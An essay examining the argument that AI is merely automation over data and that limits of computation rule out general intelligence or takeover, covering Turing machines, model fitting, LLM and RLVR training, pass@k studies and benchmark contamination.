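# AI as automation over data, and what the limits of computation imply for what it can do

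## The argument, and the basic ideas needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks that people do by thinking, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing software. Computing also has a theory of what programs cannot do. In the 1930s Alan Turing and other mathematicians proved that no program can solve certain clearly stated problems, and since the 1970s theorists have identified many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Critics of AI often apply this theory to AI itself. In their view, AI is only automation, meaning that a machine does a task that people used to do, following a procedure that people specified or fitted to examples. Their argument runs as follows.

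1. AI is automation over data.
2. Computation has proven limits.
3. So AI cannot do X (match general human intelligence, say, or design its own successor).
4. So AI cannot cause harm Y (take control of society away from people, say).

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the whole argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible because nobody can model a system as complex as the brain in a form that a computer could run. The book's summary, partly reprinted in Mind Matters' *New Routledge Book on AI* (2023), extends this claim to machines that could "will" a takeover of society.

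### How the steps can fail separately

The list leaves out two premises. The step from the limits to the inability assumes that doing X requires solving a problem that the limits put out of reach. The step from the inability to the harmlessness assumes that causing Y requires doing X. Much of the dispute is about these two premises, and an error in one claim does not refute the others.

Turing's theorems apply to current AI systems because those systems are programs, whether or not "automation" describes them well. Even if the description is accurate, it may settle very little about what they can do. A spam filter and a program that finds new mathematical proofs both carry out a procedure on data, but their abilities differ enormously.

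"Proven" is sometimes too strong a word for the limit at issue. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system. They do not claim that such a system is uncomputable once its workings are known. Their argument may be right, but it is about what science can find out, and no theorem of computing establishes it. A University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), had presented their case as resting on limits to what is "computable" that practically everyone in the field accepts.

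Even a valid theorem may not apply to the ability in question. The 2023 forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a machine roughly as versatile as a person) raises this objection to arguments based on hard problems. The theorems concern methods that solve every instance of a problem exactly. A person or machine with a practical aim usually faces particular instances, can often accept a good approximation, and may achieve the aim without solving the problem at all.

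Someone can accept every earlier step of the argument and still reject the last one. Robert J. Marks, a professor at Baylor University, argues in Salvo's *Cannot Compute* that creativity and understanding are not computable and that AI will therefore never write better AI. He rules out a machine that takes over by itself, but he still compares AI to electricity and thermonuclear energy. He expects danger both from accidents, as when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, and from malicious people, as when someone launches a swarm of armed drones.

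*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes two routes to human extinction. In the first, AI systems pursue their own goals against human interests, and writers who describe this route typically assume AGI. The second, through accidents and misuse, requires much less capable AI. The paper's example is a drug-design program that researchers used to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. A proof that AGI is impossible would weaken the case for the first route but barely affect the case for the second.

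The version of the argument that starts from hard search problems needs even more premises. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs it in eight steps, one of which is that an agent able to solve slightly larger problems gains only slightly larger rewards. That is a claim about markets, wars and laboratories, and complexity theory provides no evidence for or against it. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, because they would only need better rough methods than humans have.

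A faulty argument can have a true conclusion, and AI might prove limited or harmless for reasons unrelated to theorems. It makes sense to check the argument in its own order, starting with whether the description of AI fits and then asking what each theorem rules out. Harm comes last because a limit protects people only if the harm depends on the ability that the limit rules out.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

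An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of instructions so exact that someone could follow them without knowing what they are for. To prove things about all algorithms, Turing needed a precise model of whoever follows the instructions, and in 1936 he described one. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state of the machine and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Two rules are enough to add one to a number written as strokes. One moves the head right whenever it reads a stroke, and the other writes a stroke at the first blank and stops the machine, so three strokes become four.

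The Turing machine, though primitive, matters because of the Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an idealised person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. It is not a theorem, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, but the rival definitions that mathematicians proposed turned out to cover the same set of calculations. Marks concludes that a problem no Turing machine can solve will also be beyond the computers of the future, since a Turing machine may take a billion times longer than a modern computer but can do everything that the computer can. Critics of AI are right that faster chips and larger data centres make no difference to such a problem.

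A program that learns from data still falls under the thesis. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) follows a common definition of machine learning as building computer systems that improve automatically through experience, and takes "machine" to mean a computing machine in Turing's sense. Nobody chose the numbers inside such a system one by one, but the system still follows exact rules when it uses them.

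### Fitting a model to data

Machine learning means setting the adjustable numbers of a program so that it does well on examples or on a reward, instead of writing its rules by hand. A very small case shows the whole procedure. A courier records three trips: 1 km took 5 minutes, 2 km took 7 minutes and 3 km took 12. The model is a straight line, time = *a* + *b* × distance, so it has two adjustable numbers. Training consists in choosing *a* and *b* so that the line misses the recorded times by as little as possible, and a common measure of the miss is the average squared error:

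$$\text{training error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{predicted}_i-\text{actual}_i)^2$$

The best choice is *a* = 1 and *b* = 3.5. The line gives 4.5, 8 and 11.5 minutes for the three trips. These are off by 0.5, 1 and 0.5 minutes, so the training error is (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.5. For a fourth trip of 4 km, the line predicts 1 + 3.5 × 4 = 15 minutes.

The three records are also consistent with other answers. The curve time = 6 − 2.5*d* + 1.5*d*², where *d* is the distance, passes exactly through all three points, so its training error is zero. It predicts 20 minutes for the fourth trip. If the trip takes 16 minutes, the line was the better model despite its larger training error. Choosing a straight line before looking at the data reflects a preference for simple patterns. This is an example of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer some patterns to others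 before it has seen the data. Every learning method needs one, because infinitely many curves pass through any three points.

How well the line predicts the fourth trip also depends on where that trip comes from. A distribution is the pattern of how likely each case is, and training examples and later cases each come from one. If the courier keeps to the same streets at the same hours, old and new trips share a distribution. With a few hundred records instead of three, a straight line's training error would then be a fair guide to its future errors. But if a flood closes a bridge and the 4 km take 40 minutes, the line is off by 25 minutes, while its training error is still 0.5.

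Landgrebe and Smith base their case against machine learning on this gap. They point out that the mathematical guarantees for learning assume that training cases and later cases come from one fixed distribution, while people and their surroundings keep producing cases that no past sample covers. A low training error therefore guarantees nothing about such cases, though the model may still handle some of them well. The courier's line, for example, would still be nearly right on a day with slightly heavier traffic. Finding out how well a given system works beyond its examples requires testing it.

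### How developers make a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained by the same procedure, with billions of adjustable numbers or more. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training software works out whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the penalty, shifts all of them a little in the better direction, and moves on to the next stretch of text. To write, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

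Predicting text as well as possible sometimes takes a sophisticated strategy. *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the example of a transcript of a game between two copies of a strong chess program, where the best way to predict the next move is to run a chess program. The post adds that training may never arrive at such a strategy, at any scale, so the example shows which strategy would predict best, not what models learn.

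Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and the training makes those that score well more likely. For example, the model might write eight answers to a programming task. If two pass the tests, the training makes the steps that led to them more likely. The score can come from automatic tests like these or from people's ratings. At this stage the model learns from its own attempts, so it can find solutions that nobody wrote down for it to copy.

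Developers often connect the model to tools. When the model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code to run, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop can go on for hours. A theorem about a program that predicts text in a single pass may therefore not hold for the larger system. Theorems about Turing machines still apply, because a model in a loop with a calculator is also a program. The exception is when a tool brings in something from outside, such as a measurement or a person's answer.

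### Four kinds of limit

There are problems that no program can solve, however much time and memory it has. In his Salvo article, Marks gives the simple example of deciding whether any given program will ever print the number 3. The answer is obvious for some programs, such as one whose first line prints 3, but no single method gives the right answer for all programs. Theorists call such problems undecidable.

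For other problems, a correct program exists but apparently no fast one. To find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, a computer can try every order. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips and twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶. Cleverer methods avoid most of that work, but nobody has found one that is always exact and stays fast as the list grows. The problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investment firm's blog, Keith Adams (2026) centres his case against fears of superintelligence on the argument that hard problems would limit a machine of any intelligence, much as they limit people. He acknowledges that nobody has proved the underlying conjecture, P ≠ NP, though nearly all specialists believe it.

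Even when a fast program exists, the available data may also fail to determine which program it is. The courier's three trips are a small example, since the line and the curve both fit them well. Landgrebe and Smith raise an objection of this kind, based on ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, because the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is about 0.949. They conclude that past samples of such processes cannot represent their future. This conclusion is too general, since the rule of their gamble never changes and a program given data from enough rounds would learn both multipliers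 and their odds. They reply that real complex systems lack even that regularity. Their argument then depends on how irregular human life is, which non-ergodicity alone does not settle.

Finally, physics or cost can put a task out of reach even where a suitable program exists. Running the program may take more energy, chips or money than anyone has, or measurements that nobody can take. Landgrebe and Smith note that an exact simulation of a brain would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a serious obstacle to copying a brain particle by particle, but not to reaching some of its abilities by another route, as chess programs did without a model of any grandmaster. Cost limits also ease as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, but neither change can make an undecidable problem decidable.

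## What people mean when they call AI automation

The argument starts from the premise that AI is automation over data, but people who say this can mean different things. Some are describing how the programs work, while others are objecting to the word "intelligence" or predicting what such programs will never be able to do. What follows from the premise depends on which claim the speaker is making.

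### Machines that only follow orders

The oldest version comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to restrain exaggerated hopes, but she also warned that people tend to undervalue an invention once it has disappointed such hopes.

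Her claim doesn't rule out discovery. In another note she points out that the engine can solve a formula nobody has solved before, as long as someone knows which operations to carry out. She mentions the irregularities in the moon's motion. Several astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe them, and their results agreed exactly for only about a third. An engine that made no arithmetic errors would have removed one source of the disagreement. Astronomers would have learned something new from it, even though people had to supply the method.

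Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that machines often took him by surprise. This is a good answer to the view that a machine can never produce what its maker did not foresee, because a person can write rules without seeing everything that follows from them. It is a weaker answer to Lovelace's own claim. Surprise does not show originality, since dice also surprise people, and a surprising result can still come from a method that a person supplied.

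Machine learning raises a more serious difficulty for her claim, which assumes that someone knows the series of operations. The developers of a language model choose how to train it, but often nobody can say what method the trained model uses. In *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who are sceptical of grand claims about AI, say that the mathematics of language models is not mysterious but that many details of how the models work remain obscure (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026).

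A defender of Lovelace can answer that developers still give an order, which is to adjust the numbers until the program scores well. In that sense every program follows orders, and no experiment could show otherwise. But the claim then hardly limits what a program might find, because an order such as "find a proof of this statement" leaves the machine to find the proof.

### One word for many technologies

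Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the term "artificial intelligence." In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she writes that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a funding proposal for a summer project in 1956, when they needed one label for a mixed collection of research problems. People now apply it to programs that calculate protein shapes, choose chess moves, recommend products, match photographs of faces or write text. Bender argues that a single name makes these look like one flexible learner, although people built each system for its own purpose. Salespeople can then use a chatbot's fluency to make an unrelated product look impressive.

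Bender discussed *The AI Con* (2025), her book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, in an interview with GeekWire. She said "I don't think AI is a thing", but she accepted that automation has its uses and wanted to judge them case by case. She would ask what a tool automates, whose labour went into it, and whether its makers tested it on anything like the real task. In her article she cites Amazon's "just walk out" shops, where workers in India handled a payment system that customers thought was automatic.

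This is good advice for a hospital or a court thinking of buying software. But it assumes that these are all separate systems built for separate purposes, which fits a protein program and a face matcher well and language models less well. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) lists translation, summarising, question answering, programming and puzzle solving among the tasks that such models perform, sometimes as well as programs made for a single task. A description of what a language model automates is therefore either a long list or something very general, such as "producing plausible text".

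Bender's point also applies to criticism of AI. If "AI" names no single technology, then "AI cannot do X" is as vague as the advertising she attacks. Someone who accepts her view has to say which systems cannot do X, and why.

### Parrots and next words

In a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which became critics' best-known image of one. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how likely they are to occur together, without regard to what they mean.

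In her encyclopedia article, Bender compares language models with ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA could turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase, without any rules about hatred. She grants that language models are more complex, because they draw on patterns from huge amounts of text instead of a few handwritten rules, but holds that they too manipulate only the form of language.

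The parrot image combines the claim that the model predicts words with the claim that it has no sensitivity to meaning. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) separates the two. A mechanism that predicts words could in principle use meaning. The image is also inexact, because real parrots imitate sounds rather than predict words.

Bender uses the sentence "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" to argue that good translation requires an understanding of the text and of the social world, which surface patterns can only approximate. "They" most likely means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it most likely means the protestors. A French translator has to know which, because the pronoun changes. However, keeping track of who fears violence and who advocates it would help a model predict the French pronoun, just as running a chess program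 would help it predict the moves in a chess game. Whether a model does keep track, or relies on cruder cues that usually work, has to be checked for each model.

### Fitted curves and unforeseen situations

The machine-learning researcher François Chollet gives the version that bears most directly on what AI can do. His *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy* is undated but describes driverless cars as they were in about 2022 or 2023, when the company Cruise was still running a private trial in San Francisco. He defines cognitive automation as putting human abstractions into software and using it for tasks that people normally perform. Programmers can write the rules by hand, or they can collect many labelled examples and fit a curve to them. He calls the curve a sort of "interpolative database" because users can query it for points between the examples. The courier's line from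 the previous section is a small example. The courier never recorded a trip of 2.5 km, but the line gives 1 + 3.5 × 2.5 = 9.75 minutes for one.

To Chollet, intelligence means adapting to situations that nobody anticipated, across tasks that nobody specified in advance. He compares current AI to a cartoon character, which can be very lifelike but only in scenes that somebody planned. He thinks better automation will no more turn into an autonomous mind than better clocks will turn into a time machine. His main evidence is self-driving cars. Companies had spent about $100 billion on them over ten years, but the cars could handle only a controlled subset of driving situations, and even that had taken millions of lines of handwritten code. He attributes the expense to the cars' lack of adaptability, which forces engineers to plan for each kind of situation or gather a dense set of examples of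 it.

People can test this account's prediction that systems of this type will fail on tasks that neither their designers nor their training data anticipated. But the word "interpolation" does not by itself establish that they will fail. Suppose a task involves 20 measurements, each of which can take ten values. Covering every combination would take 10²⁰ examples, while Millière and Buckner cite training sets of two to four trillion tokens, or a few times 10¹². A paragraph of text allows vastly more combinations than the 20 measurements do. A model that answers a new paragraph sensibly is therefore often working far from any training example, at least if one compares the texts word by word. It can succeed there only if it has learned regularities that carry over.

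Much depends on what a model interpolates between. Millière and Buckner accept that language models blend patterns from their training data, but argue that flexible blending can yield genuinely new results. They point out that many empiricist philosophers, who trace knowledge to experience, have thought that human creativity might also rest on copying abstract patterns from past experience. Chollet and his critics can agree that a model interpolates and still disagree about how far this will take it.

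Erik J. Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, states most bluntly the view that AI is only automation. In Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025), which reprints part of a 2016 essay, he writes that today's AI is "just automation. Nothing more." In the sequel, *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, he argues that to automate a task, engineers must first represent it in a form a computer can handle, such as a tree of chess positions or a string of tokens, and then specify a finite series of steps that work on that representation. Doing both already narrows the problem, he argues, which is why the chess computer Deep Blue could not play checkers. He says language models handle a wider range of tasks because of the scale of their training, not because they have escaped this restriction.

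Larson is right that every program needs a representation and a specification, but a program can have just one of each and still be general. Turing's universal machine has a fixed table of rules, a single representation (symbols on a tape) and a single specification. It can still carry out any calculation that any computer can, once someone writes the rules of the right machine on its tape. Text is also a very broad representation, since people can write down chess games, computer programs and mathematical proofs in it. Larson may still be right that language models generalise poorly. He points to their invented facts, their brittle reasoning and GPT-5's failure, as he saw it, to keep up the earlier pace of progress. These are observations about particular models, so they may or may not hold for later ones.

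### A technology and not an agent

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after the release of GPT-5, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect it to affect society profoundly but slowly, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, and deployment requires new products, new habits and often new laws.

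Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's impacts will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing fast, so their argument does not rely on any limit to what AI can do. They found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them new readers. They offer little support for the belief that AI will soon stop improving, though people who hold it may like the phrase "normal technology". They make some separate predictions about ability, for instance that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

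In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that people should view large models as a new way to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than primarily as intelligent agents. In a later essay, Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also compress a complicated world into summaries. Such summaries lose information, and the loss can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain into poor grain until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense.

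The example suggests that something can do damage without being an agent. Farrell and Shalizi say that markets and bureaucracies lack intentions but still look monstrous to the people they harm. Their comparison is a reason to doubt stories about machines with ambitions of their own, but it does not show that the machines are harmless.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that a model trained for good average performance gives up some accuracy in rare situations to gain accuracy in common ones. In the courier's case, a change to the model might lower the squared error by 1 on each of 99 trips and raise it by 50 on one unusual trip. The average error over the 100 trips would fall by (99 − 50)/100 = 0.49, so training would favour the change. They conclude that all such models will have trouble with anything genuinely new. The calculation supports only a weaker conclusion, because a more flexible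 model might fit the unusual trip without losing accuracy on the others.

The table sorts these claims by subject and gives the kind of evidence that could count against each.

| The claim | Who makes it | What it is about | Could a test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do only what people order | Lovelace | Mechanism | Not if "score well" counts as an order |
| "AI" names no single technology | Bender | Words | No, though a test can show whether one system does many tasks |
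| Language models handle words without meaning | Bender | Mechanism | Yes, if both sides first agree on what using meaning would look like |
| Fitted models cannot adapt to the unforeseen | Chollet, Larson | Ability | Yes, with tasks that nobody planned for |
| AI affects society as other technologies have | Narayanan and Kapoor, Farrell and Shalizi | Society | Only over years, by watching what happens |

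### From "automation" to "only automation"

The word "only" turns a description of a system into a claim about what it cannot do. Millière and Buckner call this step the "Redescription Fallacy" when nothing further supports it. Critics commit it when they conclude that a system lacks some mental capacity merely because they can describe its operations in simpler terms, such as statistics, matrix multiplication or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers that strike strings, and a brain could not think because it consists of cells that fire.

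The choice of level of description is also somewhat arbitrary. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* asks why a critic should stop at "next-word predictor" and not say that the model just crunches numbers. That would be equally true, but it would leave out something useful about what the system does. A critic who prefers "predicts words" for this reason has accepted that a higher-level description can be informative, and can't easily rule out a still higher one, such as "translates" or "writes programs", without looking at what the model does.

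A description of how a program works can sometimes show that it cannot do a task. Earlier language programs represented each word as a list of numbers, and a simple way to represent a phrase was to average the lists of its words. Suppose that "law" is (2, 0) and "book" is (0, 4). The average is (1, 2) for both "law book" and "book law", so a program that receives only the average cannot tell the two phrases apart, however much data its developers give it. This argument is sound because averaging discards word order, which the task requires. It does not apply to current language models, which add information about the position of each word.

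Millière and Buckner accept arguments of this kind, and they ask critics for evidence that a system of the type described is inherently incapable of the task. The most serious attempts to supply that evidence rely on the impossibility theorems of computing, so these theorems deserve more attention than the word "automation".

Pointing out the fallacy does not show that language models think. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender takes this as an attempt to defuse her criticism. It is a weak argument, because two things can share a low-level description and differ greatly in ability. Bender also doubts that "information processing" is the best description of a brain. Earlier thinkers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery and later to telephone wiring, so the computer may be one more passing metaphor. Her doubt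 does not affect Millière and Buckner's example, which requires only that brains consist of cells that fire.

The mechanism can also matter when the behaviour is perfect. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, whose makers had stored a good answer to every question a judge might ask. It would talk like an adult human, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, because it merely looks up its answers. Millière and Buckner treat the claim that language models are Blockheads as the default hypothesis, to be rejected only if there is evidence against it. The suspicion is reasonable, since neural networks can memorise millions of randomly labelled examples. Millière and Buckner conclude that language models do more than look up memorised answers, though the models can also repeat long stretches of their training text.

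Blockhead shows that whether a system is intelligent is a separate question from what it can do. Someone might have good grounds for denying that a system is intelligent and still have to deal with everything it does, because a memorised recipe for a poison works as well as an invented one.

### Why defenders keep the description

Many people who call AI automation want to stop others from assuming abilities that nobody has demonstrated, not to prove that AI has limits. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) quote a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to prove. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

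People readily see a mind behind fluent text. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw ELIZA's rules to recognise its replies as mechanical, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and some psychologists hoped to use the program to provide more people with therapy. According to Bender, people react this way because understanding language involves working out what a speaker must have been trying to convey, and readers do this by reflex even when there is no speaker. A good conversation with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it understands anything.

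This justifies demanding evidence, as Millière and Buckner also do, but the two sides disagree about what would be enough. Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. If so, their view does not predict any test score, and none could refute it. In her encyclopedia article, Bender does name a theory of how a system produces its right answers as evidence that might count. Researchers who study the insides of trained models could in principle provide such a theory.

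The other reason for keeping the description is to hold people responsible. Bender and Inie object to sentences such as "ChatGPT helps the students" because they present the program as the actor and hide the people who built it and chose to use it. They would rather ask what a system is "good for" than what it is "good at". Bender's article draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described in 1996 how software blurs responsibility. Many people contribute to a program, its licence disclaims liability, everyone regards bugs as normal, and the computer is the nearest thing to blame. Bender gives the example of Albania, where the prime minister announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would serve as a minister and decide on public contracts, which he presented as a way to avoid corruption. She replies that such decisions almost certainly require judgment, and that elected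 officials who hand them to a program are shirking their duty.

Her conclusion about duty does not depend on the program being weak. Employers answer for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees can think for themselves. Albania's ministers would owe the public an explanation for a bad contract whether the chatbot picked the winner at random or after analyzing the bids shrewdly.

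## Testing the description against current systems

People who call AI "only automation" make several claims, and the easiest to test is the one about ability, that a system fitted to data can handle only cases close to those data. Testing it requires knowing what the system learned from and finding tasks far from that. Both are difficult, because developers reveal little about their training data, and a problem that nobody has solved may still be solvable with a well-known method.

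### Where the data come from

People used to supply nearly all the data for language models, first as text and then as ratings of the models' answers. Both sources can run short because people have written only so much, much of it is private or repeats other text, and a rater can judge only so many answers in a day. If models could learn only from these sources, the supply of human writing would cap the amount of training data, though a better learning method could still get more out of the same text.

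Models can also learn from text that other models write. In distillation, developers train a model on worked solutions written by a stronger one. This helps the weaker model, but it doesn't explain where the stronger one got its ability.

The most important data source for the automation thesis is the system's own attempts at problems, which a program scores. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 7,500 mathematics problems. The model went through the set about 20 times and wrote eight solutions to each problem every time, more than a million in total. It learned from these solutions, although people had written the problems and the correct answers.

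With this method, developers run short of checkable problems rather than text. A program can compare a number with the right answer or run code against tests, but it can't reliably score a history essay or a plan for reorganising a hospital. In such fields, developers still depend on human judgment or models that imitate it.

### Training on checkable rewards, step by step

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The developers store the correct answer, 47, with the problem. Training then goes as follows.

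1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because chance plays a part in its choice of tokens.
2. A checking program compares each final answer with 47 and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Say that two solutions get a 1.
3. The training software compares each score with the others. The average is 2/8 = 0.25. A common method called GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.433. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.
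4. The software makes the tokens of the correct solutions somewhat more probable and those of the wrong solutions somewhat less.
5. The changed model attempts the next problems, so the data change along with the model.

The checker grades only the final answer. A solution that reaches 47 through two errors that cancel out gets full marks, and one that is correct until the last line gets none. If all eight solutions are wrong, every score equals the average and the problem gives GRPO no training signal. The model has to produce a correct solution by chance before this training can make such solutions common. Critics therefore suspect that RLVR only brings out abilities a model already has.

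### Does this training add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this suspicion by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one success is

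$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The measure can show whether training has made a model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, before reinforcement learning, solves the easier one 50% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. The trained model solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both, since its chance on the harder one is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4%, while the trained model still solves only the easier one.

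Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

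Later experiments have found similar narrowing. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score rose by 2.1 points, while its score over 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The guide calls this result "decisive", which is too strong for one experiment that cost about three dollars. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changed what a model wrote without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

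*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives an idealised mathematical account in which training multiplies the probability of each problem-solving strategy by a factor that depends on how well it scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A strategy with probability zero stays at zero, but one that the base model uses once in a million attempts can become the usual one if its factor is large enough.

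The two sides are arguing about the difference between a zero chance of success and a one-in-a-million chance. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to practically every possible text, so in a trivial sense every solution is already in the base model. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually hit on the right solution, so they stick to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. They therefore found that the base model could already solve the problems within about a thousand tries. By this standard, training that turned a one-in-a-million success into a routine one would add ability.

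Chen and colleagues report gains of this sort, which they say the usual measure hides. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its chance of solving it over 256 attempts is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem cannot raise the 256-attempt score, but it still concentrates the model on a few solutions. In one run, going from 5 passes through the problems to 20 raised the single-attempt score on two harder tests from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During such training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's. For the model to learn from these problems at all, they had to penalise every wrong answer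 instead of comparing it with the others in its group.

This is some, but not yet strong, evidence that RLVR can extend what a model can do. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so some of the problems counted as unsolvable may only have been very hard. Chen and colleagues also developed a training method that raised the 256-attempt score on one competition exam from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. They used 7-billion-parameter models and a single training set, and the models Yue and colleagues used were also small by current standards, so neither team can say what much longer training does to the largest models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, concludes that the effect depends on the task. Training makes a base model more reliable at what it can already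 do, and may produce new behaviour on tasks slightly too hard for it.

The critics' position supports the automation thesis less than it seems to. If RLVR adds nothing, the ability must come from the earlier training on text, and how fitting text produced it still needs to be explained. An ability that shows up only rarely can also be useful, because anyone with a reliable checker can run 256 attempts and keep the one that passes.

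### What an ordinary test score can show

A base model may succeed on problems because they, or close copies of them, were in its training text. Researchers call this contamination, and Landgrebe and Smith cite it when they reject high test scores as evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after examining 138 problems that a strong model had often failed. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected correct code. It also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

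Memorised solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. The 59.4% figure cannot be generalised to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, and faulty problems are likely to be common among those.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare the benchmark with a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which includes code that is not publicly available. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older set. They acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They cite stronger evidence of contamination from multiple-choice tests. Researchers hid one of the wrong options, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the test.

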